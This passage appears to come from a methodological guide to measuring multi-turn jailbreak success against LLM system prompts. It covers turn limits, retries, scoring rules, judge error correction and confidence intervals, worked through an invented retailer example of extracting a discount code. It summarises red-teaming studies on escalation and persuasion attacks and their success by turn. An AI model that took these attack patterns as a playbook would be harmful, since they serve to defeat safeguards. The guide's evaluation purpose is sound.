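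The attacker must not know in advance which trials will continue. An attacker that expects three turns may ask for the discount code immediately, while one that expects eight may spend the first three on small talk. If so, the three-turn trials and the first three turns of the eight-turn trials measure different things, and the team shouldn't combine them.

### Reasons to keep a fixed limit

A fixed limit gives every condition the same maximum number of turns. Without one, a condition may come out ahead through persistence instead of skill. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five attack methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then under common rules with at most ten. Against the model Llama 3 8B, the success rate of the XTeaming method fell from 76.6% to 45.3%, dropping below that of the Crescendo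 method, which fell only from 61.0% to 57.9%. The common rules also restricted retries and restarts, so the number of exchanges may not explain the whole change.

Short trials also use less compute. Under prompt A in the invented example, the average trial takes 2.7 turns with a limit of three and 5.7 with a limit of eight. The relative difference in compute may be larger than the difference in turns, since a model usually has to process the whole conversation again at every turn. If a team has always used a three-turn limit, keeping it also lets them compare a new prompt with their earlier results, provided nothing else has changed.

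The best reason to limit trials to three turns is that the product has the same limit. If the retailer's assistant hands every customer to a human after three messages, F(3) is the rate the retailer needs. An attacker could still start eight separate conversations, and would succeed at least once 38% of the time under prompt B and 92% of the time under prompt A. Prompt B would be a good choice for this product, but a bad one if the product had no three-turn cap.

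If the product has no cap, the team should base the limit on how long a determined attacker would keep going. Clark and colleagues similarly advise basing the length of follow-up in medical studies on how soon patients with the disease tend to relapse or die. If the team records a result at every turn of an eight-turn experiment, it can also estimate F(3), as long as the attacker would have behaved the same way under a three-turn limit, but it can't estimate F(8) from a three-turn experiment.

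### Scoring any turn or only the last

In the retailer's experiment, a trial succeeds if the attacker achieves the goal at any turn. Some studies judge only the final reply, so a conversation in which the model complies at turn two but recovers at turn three counts as a failed attack. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that any-turn scoring favors attackers that hold longer conversations, because more of the model's replies can count.

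Counting failures at any turn or only at the final turn can change the size of an effect considerably. For the smaller model in Hu and colleagues, safety training reduced the share of conversations with an unsafe reply at any turn from 82% to 32%, a drop of about 60%. It reduced the share with a failure at the final turn from 56% to 2.6%, a drop of 95%. After training, the model still failed in nearly a third of conversations, but it had almost always recovered by the end.

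For a confidential discount code, only any-turn scoring makes sense, because the assistant can't take the code back by refusing later. Final-turn scoring could suit attacks whose results the assistant can undo, such as a fraudulent order that it cancels before the conversation ends. The hazard formula needs any-turn scoring because it assumes that a broken conversation stays broken. With final-turn scoring, longer conversations can have a lower success rate than shorter ones.

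### Retries within a turn

A turn limit also restricts the attacker less if retries are allowed. In a retry, the attacker deletes a failed message and the target's reply, then sends a different message. The final transcript may show three turns even though the target answered many more messages.

The common rules in *MT-JailBench* allow up to three retries per turn, so a three-turn conversation could include 12 messages if nothing else limited it. If each message had an independent 10% chance of success, the attacker would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 27% without retries. The rules also forbid restarts and cap the total at ten exchanges, but that many attempts would still give the attacker a 65% chance of success.

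Whether to allow retries depends on the product. Some chat services let users edit an earlier message and get a new reply, and an attacker would use that feature. If the retailer's customers can't do this, its test attacker shouldn't be able to either. In both cases, the team should limit the total number of messages the target answers, apply the same limit to both prompts, and keep deleted messages in its logs. Any-turn scoring also has to include the replies to deleted messages, because the attacker has already read any discount code they contained.

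## How much attack success comes after the third turn

Studies that let attacks run past three turns differ on how much a three-turn limit misses. In one, attackers had reached about 90% of their eventual successes by turn three, while in another they had reached only 32% by the third attempt. The retailer can use these studies to estimate roughly how much its limit might miss, but not whether prompts A and B lose the same share, because none of them reports success by turn for two system prompts on the same target.

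### Evidence that three turns capture most successes

*LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result. It tested whether one language model could persuade another to write an essay against an established fact, such as human-caused climate change. Three models served as both attacker and target on six topics, with ten five-turn conversations for each combination of attacker, target and topic, or 540 in all. The target had written such an essay in 6% of conversations by turn one, 22% by turn two, 26% by turn three and 28.7% (155 of 540) by turn five. Only about 15 of the successes first came in turns four and five.

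The attacker's instructions may explain part of this pattern. The attacker had to ask for the essay in turn one, change its approach if the target refused in the first two or three turns, and request a final version in turn five. That plan leaves few new things to try after turn three.

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran 7,525 attacks with a limit of eight turns. The attacker succeeded in 69.6% of them, and the successful attacks took 3.3 turns on average. The attacker also succeeded in 21.9% of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns, so about 12% of all successes came at turn six or later. This and the average put the share of successes that came by turn three between 30% and 88%. The bottom of that range is unlikely because it would require every success by turn three to come at turn one, and the attack method works by gradual escalation.

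The attacker could also retry up to two failed messages per conversation. The turn count excludes these retries, so a success recorded at turn three may have taken five messages.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) allowed up to ten turns, which it calls rounds, in each of 15 conversations. Four attacks succeeded, three at turn one and one at turn two, so the average success came at turn 1.25. The other 11 reached the limit without a success. Four successes are too few to show how often attacks succeed late. Even if all the trials were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of successes that come by turn three would run from 40% to 100%. The 11 failures are also compatible with a late success rate as high as 28% among conversations with no success in the first two turns.

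### Evidence that three turns miss many

Jain and colleagues recorded the round in which each success occurred across 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. Each round is a separate attempt rather than a turn, but the attacker learns from one round to the next much as it would in a conversation. The table gives the number of successes by each round, with 315 battles per target.

| By round | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All targets |
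|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 35 |
| 5 | 13 | 12 | 23 | 48 |
| 10 | 23 | 21 | 41 | 85 |
| 15 | 25 | 30 | 53 | 108 |

Only 35 of the 108 successes, or 32%, came by round three. Another 23 came in the last five rounds, so a higher round limit would probably have lowered this share further. Claude Opus 4.6 had more failures than GPT-5.4 by round three but fewer by round 15. Neither gap is statistically significant, so the reversal may not be real, but a team that looked only at the first three rounds would not have seen it.

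*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence for late successes than its rising curve suggests. The study trained an attacker for conversations of up to five turns. The share of conversations with a fully harmful reply rose from 26.1% at turn one to 60% at turn four and then leveled off. The figures for the first four turns add up to more than 100%, so they can't be the shares of conversations that first succeeded at each turn. Either some conversations are counted at several turns, or each figure covers only the conversations still running.

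The same attacker averaged 2.79 messages per attack across ten targets. If conversations stopped at the first success, that average means at least 40% of the successes probably came by turn three, and possibly nearly all did.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divided an attack into five phases, limited how many the attacker could use, and found that success rose sharply once the fourth was allowed. Each limit had 42 trials, covering six targets and seven goals. The attacker succeeded in 12 trials with the first two phases, 15 with the first three, 41 with the first four, and 41 with all five.

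The phases normally have budgets of two, two, three, two and three turns, so even the tightest cap allowed about four turns. The jump came somewhere between seven and nine turns. Shen and colleagues ran each capped setting only once. Chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 to 41, but the scoring may explain much of it. Only the final phase's checklist counted as success, and a capped attack could reach it only if the target gave something away early.

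Human attackers often keep going past turn three. The 82 attacks in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* averaged 6.7 turns with a maximum of 26, so at least 13 of them ran longer than three turns. The participants rated 52 attacks as successes, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures. But the average is for all 82 attacks, not just the successes, and the study does not report the turn at which each success occurred, so the share of successes that came by turn three could be almost anything.

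| Study | Conversations | Limit | Share of successes by turn three | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nogueira and colleagues | 540 | 5 turns | About 90% | Attacker followed a five-turn plan |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | 7,525 | 8 turns | Between 30% and 88% | One attack method; retries left out of the turn count |
| Owiredu-Ashley | 15 | 10 turns | 4 of 4 | Only four successes |
| Jain and colleagues | 945 | 15 rounds | 32% (35 of 108) | Rounds are separate attempts, not turns |
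| Guo and colleagues | 200 goals per target | 5 turns | Probably at least 40% | Figures by turn don't show first successes |
| Shen and colleagues | 42 per setting | 15 turns | Not recoverable | Phases are not turns; each cap run once |
| *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* | 82 | 45-minute session | Not recoverable | Lengths include failed attacks |

### Why the studies disagree

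Part of the disagreement comes from the studies' different limits. A study can count only the successes that occur before it stops, so a shorter limit raises the share that falls in the first three turns. If Jain and colleagues had stopped at five rounds, the first three would have accounted for 35 of 48 successes, or 73%. At ten rounds the share would have been 41%, and at 15 it was 32%. The 90% in the persuasion study is a share of the successes within five turns, and nobody knows how many those attackers would have had in 15.

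The share of success that comes late also depends on the attacker's strength. In the persuasion study, the weakest attacker, Grok 4.20, had succeeded in 11% of its conversations by turn two and finished at 12%. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, had succeeded in 32% by turn two and finished at 41%. It was ahead at every turn and made a larger share of its gains after turn two. A team that uses a weak attacker may therefore see success level off early and wrongly conclude that three turns are enough.

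An attacker can also get worse as a conversation goes on. Owiredu-Ashley had trained the attacker on single-turn examples. In preliminary runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker began to drift from its goal after about 15 turns and eventually agreed politely with the target. The main experiment used a shorter limit and extra instructions to prevent this, but the attacker still sometimes refused to write an attack. The lack of late successes may reflect the attacker's weaknesses as well as the targets' strength.

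Attacks succeed sooner against some targets than others. In the persuasion study, Claude Opus 4.7 as the target produced an essay at turn one in 17% of conversations and by turn five in 51%, while Grok 4.20 reached only 11% by turn five. In Jain and colleagues' results, 48% of successes against Claude Opus 4.6 came by round three, compared with 23% against GPT-5.4. That difference could be chance (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's test), but if it is real, a three-round limit would miss a much larger share of successes against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6.

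Whether the target can see the earlier part of the attack also matters. The targets that Owiredu-Ashley tested saw the whole conversation, and their replies had mostly settled into refusals by turns six to ten. In the main experiment by Jain and colleagues, each attempt went to a target with no memory of the earlier ones, so those attempts could not make it more likely to refuse. Success over 15 such attempts may keep rising where success over 15 turns of one conversation would level off.

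Attackers almost never achieve some goals, however long the attack lasts. In the persuasion study, they obtained an essay denying the Holocaust in one of 90 conversations. Such goals add few successes, so they barely affect the share of successes that comes by turn three. But they add conversations to the total, which shrinks the late gain in percentage points. The 15 or so late successes were less than 3% of all 540 conversations. If they all came from the three easier topics, they were more than 5% of the conversations on those topics.

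Some of these failures occurred because the attacker refused to attack, so they don't show that the target is strong. The attacker Qwen3.5-397B declined to make the opening request in all 29 of its classified conversations about Holocaust denial, and in 17 of 30 about race and intelligence. Extra turns do little to help in such trials. A team should count them separately before it concludes that a goal is out of reach.

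Finally, some strategies need preparation. The persuasion attacker made its request in its first message, so it could succeed immediately. The attacker that Shen and colleagues built was designed to spend its early phases gathering information about the target, including what it would refuse. Against the same target, the first kind of attacker's success rate would tend to level off early, while the second kind's would tend to jump in later turns.

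### Cutting records short and giving the attacker less time

A team with records of eight-turn trials can count how many succeeded by turn three. That count may differ from the number that would succeed if the attacker expected only three turns.

Suppose the retailer's attacker expects eight turns, and succeeds by turn three in 5% of trials and by turn eight in 50%. If we cut these records off at turn three, we would estimate that a three-turn limit misses 90% of the successes. But if the same attacker succeeds in 20% of trials when it is told it has only three turns, the limit misses 60%.

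Cutting records of eight-turn attacks at turn three will usually understate what an attacker limited to three turns can do, because the best plan for three turns succeeds by turn three at least as often as any plan made for eight. But real attackers don't always find the best plan. When Guo and colleagues trained attackers with limits from one to seven turns, success against three targets rose until the limit reached five and fell slightly at seven. They suspect that longer attacks were harder to learn because the training signal came only at the end. Cut records can't show such a fall, because every conversation that succeeds by turn five also counts as a success by turn seven.

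Jain and colleagues got the 32% by cutting off saved battle records at round three, and they warn that this kind of rescoring does not estimate how a newly run attack would perform. Their attackers might have done better in three rounds if they had been limited to three. Thirteen battles ended early on events that did not meet the final definition of success. If all thirteen had gone on to succeed after round three, the share of successes by round three would be 29% instead of 32%.

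New trials with a turn cap also need an attacker that plans for the cap. Shen and colleagues ran new trials, but they used an attacker built for five phases and stopped it before the phase in which it asks for the harmful content. Its 12 successes in 42 trials are therefore poor evidence of how often an attacker that plans for four turns would succeed.

The distinction can also affect a comparison of prompts. A strict prompt might stop a rushed attacker but fail against a patient one. Records of the patient attacker, cut off after three turns, would then not show the prompt's main benefit. If the retailer's product ends every conversation after three turns, the team should test it with an attacker that plans for three.

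### A pilot with a longer limit

The retailer can measure how much attack success its three-turn limit misses by giving some trials more turns. Suppose it can run 200 trials of each prompt. It gives 160 of them a limit of three turns and 40 a limit of twelve, assigning the limits at random within each goal so that both groups have the same mix of goals. The attacker knows the limit in every trial. Each group uses at most 480 turns per prompt.

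The team should record the turn of the first success in every trial and analyze the two groups separately. Invented results might look like this:

| Result | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-turn trials: successes | 72 of 160 (45%) | 24 of 160 (15%) |
| Twelve-turn trials: successes by turn three | 15 of 40 (38%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Twelve-turn trials: successes by turn twelve | 24 of 40 (60%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
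| Twelve-turn trials: first successes in turns ten to twelve | 1 | 4 |

The share of attack success that the three-turn limit misses is

share missed = 1 − (success rate with three turns / success rate with twelve turns).

The share of attack success that comes after the third turn is 1 − 45/60, or 25%, for prompt A and 1 − 15/40, or 63%, for prompt B. Using records of the longer conversations cut at the third turn would give higher shares, 38% and 75%, because the attacker was spreading its attack over more turns. The team should say which calculation it used.

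The ratio of the two prompts' success rates changes with the turn limit unless the shorter trials miss the same share of successes under both. Here they miss a larger share under B. The attacker succeeds three times as often under A as under B with three turns, but only one and a half times as often with twelve. The gap falls from 30 percentage points to 20. Prompt B still looks better, but a report based only on the short trials would exaggerate its advantage.

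A pilot of this size gives only a rough answer. If the trials are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about zero to 45% for prompt A and from 36% to 78% for prompt B. The twelve-turn comparison of 24 successes against 16 is not significant on its own (p is about 0.12). How precisely a team can estimate the share missed depends mostly on the number of successes, not the number of trials. A team working from cut records needs about 100 successes to guarantee a margin of error of 10 percentage points. That takes 250 trials if the attacker succeeds 40% of the time, and nearly 900 at the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues observed.

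Long trials can also require many more rounds when attacks rarely succeed, because most trials run to the limit. The 945 battles took 13,189 rounds, while a limit of three rounds would have required at most 2,835. Jain and colleagues used more than four times as many rounds to find about three times as many successes.

Before running the pilot, the team should decide what result would make it change the turn limit for the main experiment. It might keep three turns if that limit misses few of the successful attacks under either prompt, and switch to twelve if the share missed differs enough between the prompts to affect which one the team chooses. An inconclusive pilot is a reason to run more long trials rather than assume that three turns are enough.

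The team should also check whether attacks were still succeeding near the turn limit. Under prompt B, four of the 16 successes came in the last three turns, so twelve turns may not be enough either, and the 63% estimate is probably too low. The retailer could report the result for B this way: "Attackers limited to three turns succeeded in 24 of 160 trials (15%). Attackers with twelve turns succeeded in 16 of 40 (40%), and four of those successes came after turn nine."

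## Errors in deciding whether an attack succeeded

A result such as 24 successes in 160 trials counts the trials the judge labeled as successes. The judge can count a failed attack as a success (a false positive) or miss a real success (a false negative). If either mistake is more common under one prompt than the other, it can create a false difference between the prompts or hide a real one.

### How mistakes change the success rate

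The true-positive rate is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes. The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the team will observe

observed rate = true-positive rate × true success rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true success rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. It follows that the judge recognizes 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes on the first system (0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46), compared with 90% and 30% on the second. The measured rates differ because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly false positives on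 the second.

More trials would not help, because the observed rates would settle at 46% and 60% instead of 50%. With 196 trials per system, a team would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference that doesn't exist, and with 1,000 it would be almost certain to find one.

### Prompts that change the judge's errors

The retailer tests the same model under both prompts, but a system prompt can change how a model writes. Prompt B might make the assistant more apologetic, even in replies that give away the discount code. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of a reply, could raise the share of harmful replies that safety judges missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset.

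Suppose the attacker succeeds 30% of the time under both prompt A and prompt B, and the judge wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If the judge recognizes 90% of successes under A but only 66% under B, the observed rates will be 30.5% and 23.3%, and B will seem to reduce attack success even though it has no effect. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which observed success rates fell as the target's replies got longer, and suggest that judge errors may be the reason.

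In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) measured this kind of error across prompt conditions. Crayton asked six models about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then used different follow-up prompts to see which led to more false claims. The automatic judge had an overall F1 score (a common measure of accuracy) of 0.916 out of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 reply in 38) under one prompt to 33.3% (7 in 21) under another. A test across all six prompts did not establish that the rates differed.

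A larger check on 300 matched cases gives better evidence. According to the automatic judge, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more false claims than a neutral one. When a second model rated the same replies, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer significant. The gap between the two estimates was 7.0 points (95% confidence interval: 1.3 to 12.8). In a second comparison, the difference shrank from 11.3 points to 7.0, and in a third it hardly changed. No humans rated the replies, so the study shows how far two automatic methods can disagree about a comparison, but not which one was right.

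### Equal errors in both conditions

If the judge's error rates are the same under both prompts, they shrink a real difference but can't create a false one. Subtracting the formula for B from the formula for A leaves the true difference multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A judge with rates of 90% and 10% therefore shrinks every difference by a fifth. The table shows how this changes the number of trials needed for 80% power.

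| True rates | Observed rates | Trials per prompt, perfect judge | Trials per prompt, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% and 15% | 46% and 22% | 33 | 58 |
| 10% and 5% | 18% and 14% | 432 | 1,315 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 10.8% and 10.4% | 4,670 | about 93,000 |

False positives matter most when successes are rare. At a true success rate of 1%, this judge wrongly counts 11 failures as successes for every success it correctly identifies.

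False positives also build up when the judge reads many replies. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed replies as successes would credit the attacker with 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attempt worked, assuming its mistakes are independent. The same happens within a conversation if success at any turn counts. Under the same assumption, a false-positive rate of 5% per reply becomes 14% over three turns and 34% over eight, so some apparent late successes may be judging errors. *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), which argues that safety evaluations lack robustness, recommends checking successes by hand wherever possible, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

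### How much judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues scored eight types of attack with three judges. One type succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) under a trained classifier, and 4 (2.7%) under a language model with written scoring instructions. Keyword matching counts any reply as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one target and found that 31 had put the request into English without answering it.

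The judges used different definitions of success, and nobody had checked the model-based judge against human labels, so these gaps don't measure error directly. The model-based judge also wasn't always the strictest, since another type of attack scored 37.3% with it and zero with the classifier. In a separate experiment, an informal manual review found success on about 42% of goals, compared with 50% for the model-based judge, 80% for the classifier and 100% for keyword matching.

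Human labels give a better idea of the errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to attacks and reports that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled replies as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that judges find easy, so the result describes difficult cases rather than a typical set of trials. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful, although its text gives the figure as 78%.

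The size of the disagreement also depends on the attack and the model. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million replies and found biases of up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models.

Judges can give a reply different scores and still agree on whether the attack succeeded. In Owiredu-Ashley's study, three judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a reply needed at least a 4 to count as a success. Most disagreements were between 1 and 2, which are both refusals, and all three judges agreed on the four successes. But in several other cases, a single judge would have reached a different verdict from the panel. High agreement would not have proved the judges accurate, since they could all make the same mistake.

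### Written criteria and blind judging

The team should write down what counts as a success before the first trial. For the discount code, the criterion might be that a reader could work out the whole code from the assistant's replies. A program that searches for the exact code would produce almost no false positives, but it would miss a code the assistant gave in pieces. For a fraudulent refund, the payment records are better evidence than the conversation. Nguyen and colleagues advise stating whether success means that the target didn't refuse, gave useful help or completed the task.

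Judges should also not know which prompt condition a transcript comes from, because someone who expects prompt B to be safer may count borderline attacks against it as failures. The team can remove the system prompt from each transcript, replace the condition's name with a random code and shuffle the transcripts together. People who check an automatic judge shouldn't see its verdicts either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, which biases labelers toward agreeing with the judge.

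Blinding prevents favoritism but not errors caused by style, which remains in the transcript and may even reveal the prompt.

### Labeling a sample from each condition

To measure the remaining errors, people have to label some of the trials from each condition. In an experiment with forty trials, they can label all of them and skip the automatic judge. In a larger one, they should label a random sample that includes trials the judge counted as failures. Labeling only the apparent successes, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, shows how many are real but not how many successes the judge missed.

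Choosing mostly difficult cases is also misleading. Under the neutral prompt in Crayton's study, the second model confirmed 67% of the judge's positive labels in a sample weighted toward difficult cases and 96% in a balanced one.

Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for any new attack or defense. That should expose a badly broken judge, but it is too few to show that the judge's error rates are the same under two prompts. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-positive rates of around 20% and 30% takes about 292 failed attacks per condition.

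### Correcting the observed rates

Once the team has estimated the judge's error rates, it can solve the first formula for the true success rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. For the two systems in the example, it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%.

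The team needs to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each prompt. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of error rates for both sides of a comparison can make the result worse. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than another. A judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. This judge was very poor: its true-positive and false-positive rates differed by only 0.09 on one of the models. The judge's error rates would probably differ less between two prompts on the same model, but the team can't know that without labels from both.

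### Uncertainty from the labeled sample

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the interval for a corrected rate has to allow for both samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² × t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)².

Here p is the observed rate in n judged trials, θ is the corrected rate, t and f are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of successes and failures labeled by people. In simulations with 1,000 judged and 200 labeled cases, 95% intervals based on this variance contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw verdicts almost never contained it.

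Suppose the retailer's judge scores 400 trials per prompt, and people label another 100 per prompt that the judge also scores. The true success rates are 45% and 15%, and the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates are 90% and 10% under both prompts. If every sample matched these rates exactly and all trials were independent, the results would be:

| Method | Difference between A and B | 95% confidence interval |
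|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 24 points | 18 to 30 |
| Corrected, treating the error rates as exact | 30 points | 22 to 38 |
| Corrected, allowing for the labeled sample | 30 points | 17 to 43 |
| Human labels alone | 30 points | 18 to 42 |
| PPI++ | 30 points | 21 to 39 |

Treating the judge's error rates as exact makes the corrected estimate look much more precise than it is. With the full uncertainty included, it is slightly worse than an estimate from the 200 human labels alone. Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive, correcting for a judge this accurate beats using human labels alone only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%, even with unlimited judged trials. Many attack success rates are below 17%.

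The last row uses PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that combines the two sources more efficiently. It starts with the success rate in the human-labeled trials. If the judge finds a higher success rate in the other trials than in the labeled ones, PPI++ raises the estimate by a fraction of that gap. If the judge finds a lower rate, PPI++ lowers the estimate in the same way. The fraction is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels. Fiedler found PPI++ the most reliable of the methods tested, although in the biology example it estimated the 4.8-point difference at about 15 points.

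None of these methods can make up for very few labels. With 48 labeled replies per prompt, Crayton's correction reduced a difference of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate depended on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The variance formula also assumes independent trials. For trials that share goals, the retailer can adapt a method from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which corrected a judge's verdicts on reviews of 82 scientific papers. The team draws goals at random with replacement, keeping each goal's trials together, and recalculates the observed rates. It then draws new error rates from the range that the labeled sample supports, corrects each prompt's rate and records the difference between the corrected rates. After 10,000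 repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval.

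## Intervals and tests for the difference between conditions

The attacker succeeded in 9 of the retailer's 20 trials under prompt A and in 3 of 20 under prompt B, a difference of 30 percentage points. A good small-sample method gives an interval of about 2 to 53 points for the true difference, and standard tests give different answers on whether the result is significant. These calculations assume 40 independent trials and an accurate judge. The uncertainty is greater if the retailer wants to compare the prompts on goals it hasn't tested.

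### The normal approximation

The usual 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here the standard error is √[(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 20] = 0.137, so the interval is 30 ± 26.8 points, or about 3 to 57.

This method treats the observed rates as normally distributed and calculates their standard errors as if the observed rates were the true ones. Neither assumption is safe in a small sample. For prompt B alone, the method gives an interval from −1% to 31%, although a success rate can't be negative. If the attacker had never succeeded, the interval would have zero width.

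Normal intervals also miss the true value too often. Suppose the true success rate is 15%. In about 18% of experiments with 20 trials, the attacker succeeds at most once, and the whole interval falls below 15%. Occasionally the interval is too high instead, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 82% of the time.

### Wilson and Newcombe intervals

The Wilson interval contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the limits are

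(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval for prompt A is (0.546 ± 0.238) / 1.192, or 26% to 66%. For prompt B it is (0.246 ± 0.184) / 1.192, or 5% to 36%. The limits of a Wilson interval stay between 0 and 100%. In the example with a true rate of 15%, the interval contains that rate about 98% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. This guarantee makes the interval wider, at 23% to 68% for A and 3% to 38% for B.

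Newcombe's interval for the difference combines the two Wilson intervals. Let d be the observed difference, l_A and u_A the Wilson limits for A, and l_B and u_B those for B:

lower limit = d − √[(p_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p_B)²]

upper limit = d + √[(u_A − p_A)² + (p_B − l_B)²]

The lower limit depends on how low A's rate could be and how high B's could be, since that combination would make the difference small. For the retailer, the lower limit is 0.30 − √(0.192² + 0.210²) = 0.015 and the upper limit is 0.30 + √(0.208² + 0.098²) = 0.530, so the interval runs from about 2 to 53 percentage points. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* lists several packages that calculate this interval and recommends against the normal interval.

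### Why the interval and the test disagree

Newcombe's interval excludes zero, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.08 for the same data. With 12 successes in total, chance alone would produce a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 3 in 8.2% of experiments, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 2 in 1.4%. Keeping the risk of a false positive below 5% therefore means counting 9 to 3 as not significant. Because no split falls between 9 to 3 and 10 to 2, the actual risk with 12 successes is only 1.4%.

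Newcombe's method is less strict than Fisher's test. PSI AIMS classes it with methods designed for 95% coverage on average, which may fall short for some true rates, whereas stricter methods are designed for at least 95% at every true rate. A continuity correction moves Newcombe's method into the stricter class. The corrected interval for the retailer runs from −2 to 55 points, which includes zero and so agrees with Fisher's test. Less strict tests agree with the uncorrected interval. Pearson's chi-squared test gives p = 0.04, and a "mid-p" version of Fisher's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives p = 0.048.

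All these methods are defensible, so a team that chooses after seeing the data can report whichever answer it prefers. The retailer should name its test and interval before the first trial. If it planned its sample size for Fisher's test, it should use that test to decide significance. It can still report Newcombe's interval to show how large the difference might be, but should explain why the two may disagree. Here the disagreement matters little, because both methods put the result close to the threshold for significance.

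### Overlapping intervals

The Wilson intervals for A and B overlap between 26% and 36%. The overlap doesn't show that the prompts might be equally safe, because A's true rate is unlikely to be near the bottom of its interval while B's is near the top.

Two equally wide 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates differ by about 2.8 standard errors of the difference, but 1.96 is enough for significance at the 0.05 level. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore like testing at p < 0.006. For example, 50 successes in 100 trials under one prompt and 34 in 100 under another give intervals of 40% to 60% and 25% to 44%. These overlap, yet even Fisher's test gives p = 0.03.

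### The Beta posterior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which success rates are plausible before any trials, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) after s successes in n trials. The posterior is Beta(10, 12) for prompt A and Beta(4, 18) for prompt B. The middle 95% of each posterior is a 95% credible interval for that prompt's true success rate.

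| Method | Prompt A | Prompt B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 23% to 67% | −1% to 31% | 3 to 57 points |
| Wilson, with Newcombe for the difference | 26% to 66% | 5% to 36% | 2 to 53 points |
| Clopper–Pearson | 23% to 68% | 3% to 38% | – |
| Beta posterior | 26% to 66% | 5% to 36% | 1 to 52 points |

The posterior also gives the probability that one prompt is safer. The team draws a rate at random from each distribution, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often A's rate is higher. For the retailer, the probability that B is safer is about 98%. The probability that B lowers the success rate by at least 10 points, which may matter more to the decision, is about 90%.

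A 98% probability is consistent with a p-value of 0.08 because the p-value includes lopsided splits in both directions and Fisher's test is conservative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors. If the retailer used the prior that most strongly favored A stopping every attack and B stopping none, the probability that B is safer would be 96%, which matches a one-sided Fisher p-value of 0.04.

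However, the uniform prior assumes a 49% chance, before any trials, that the two prompts differ by more than 30 percentage points, which few teams would expect from a change of wording. A more skeptical prior would give a probability below 98%.

### Simulations of small evaluations

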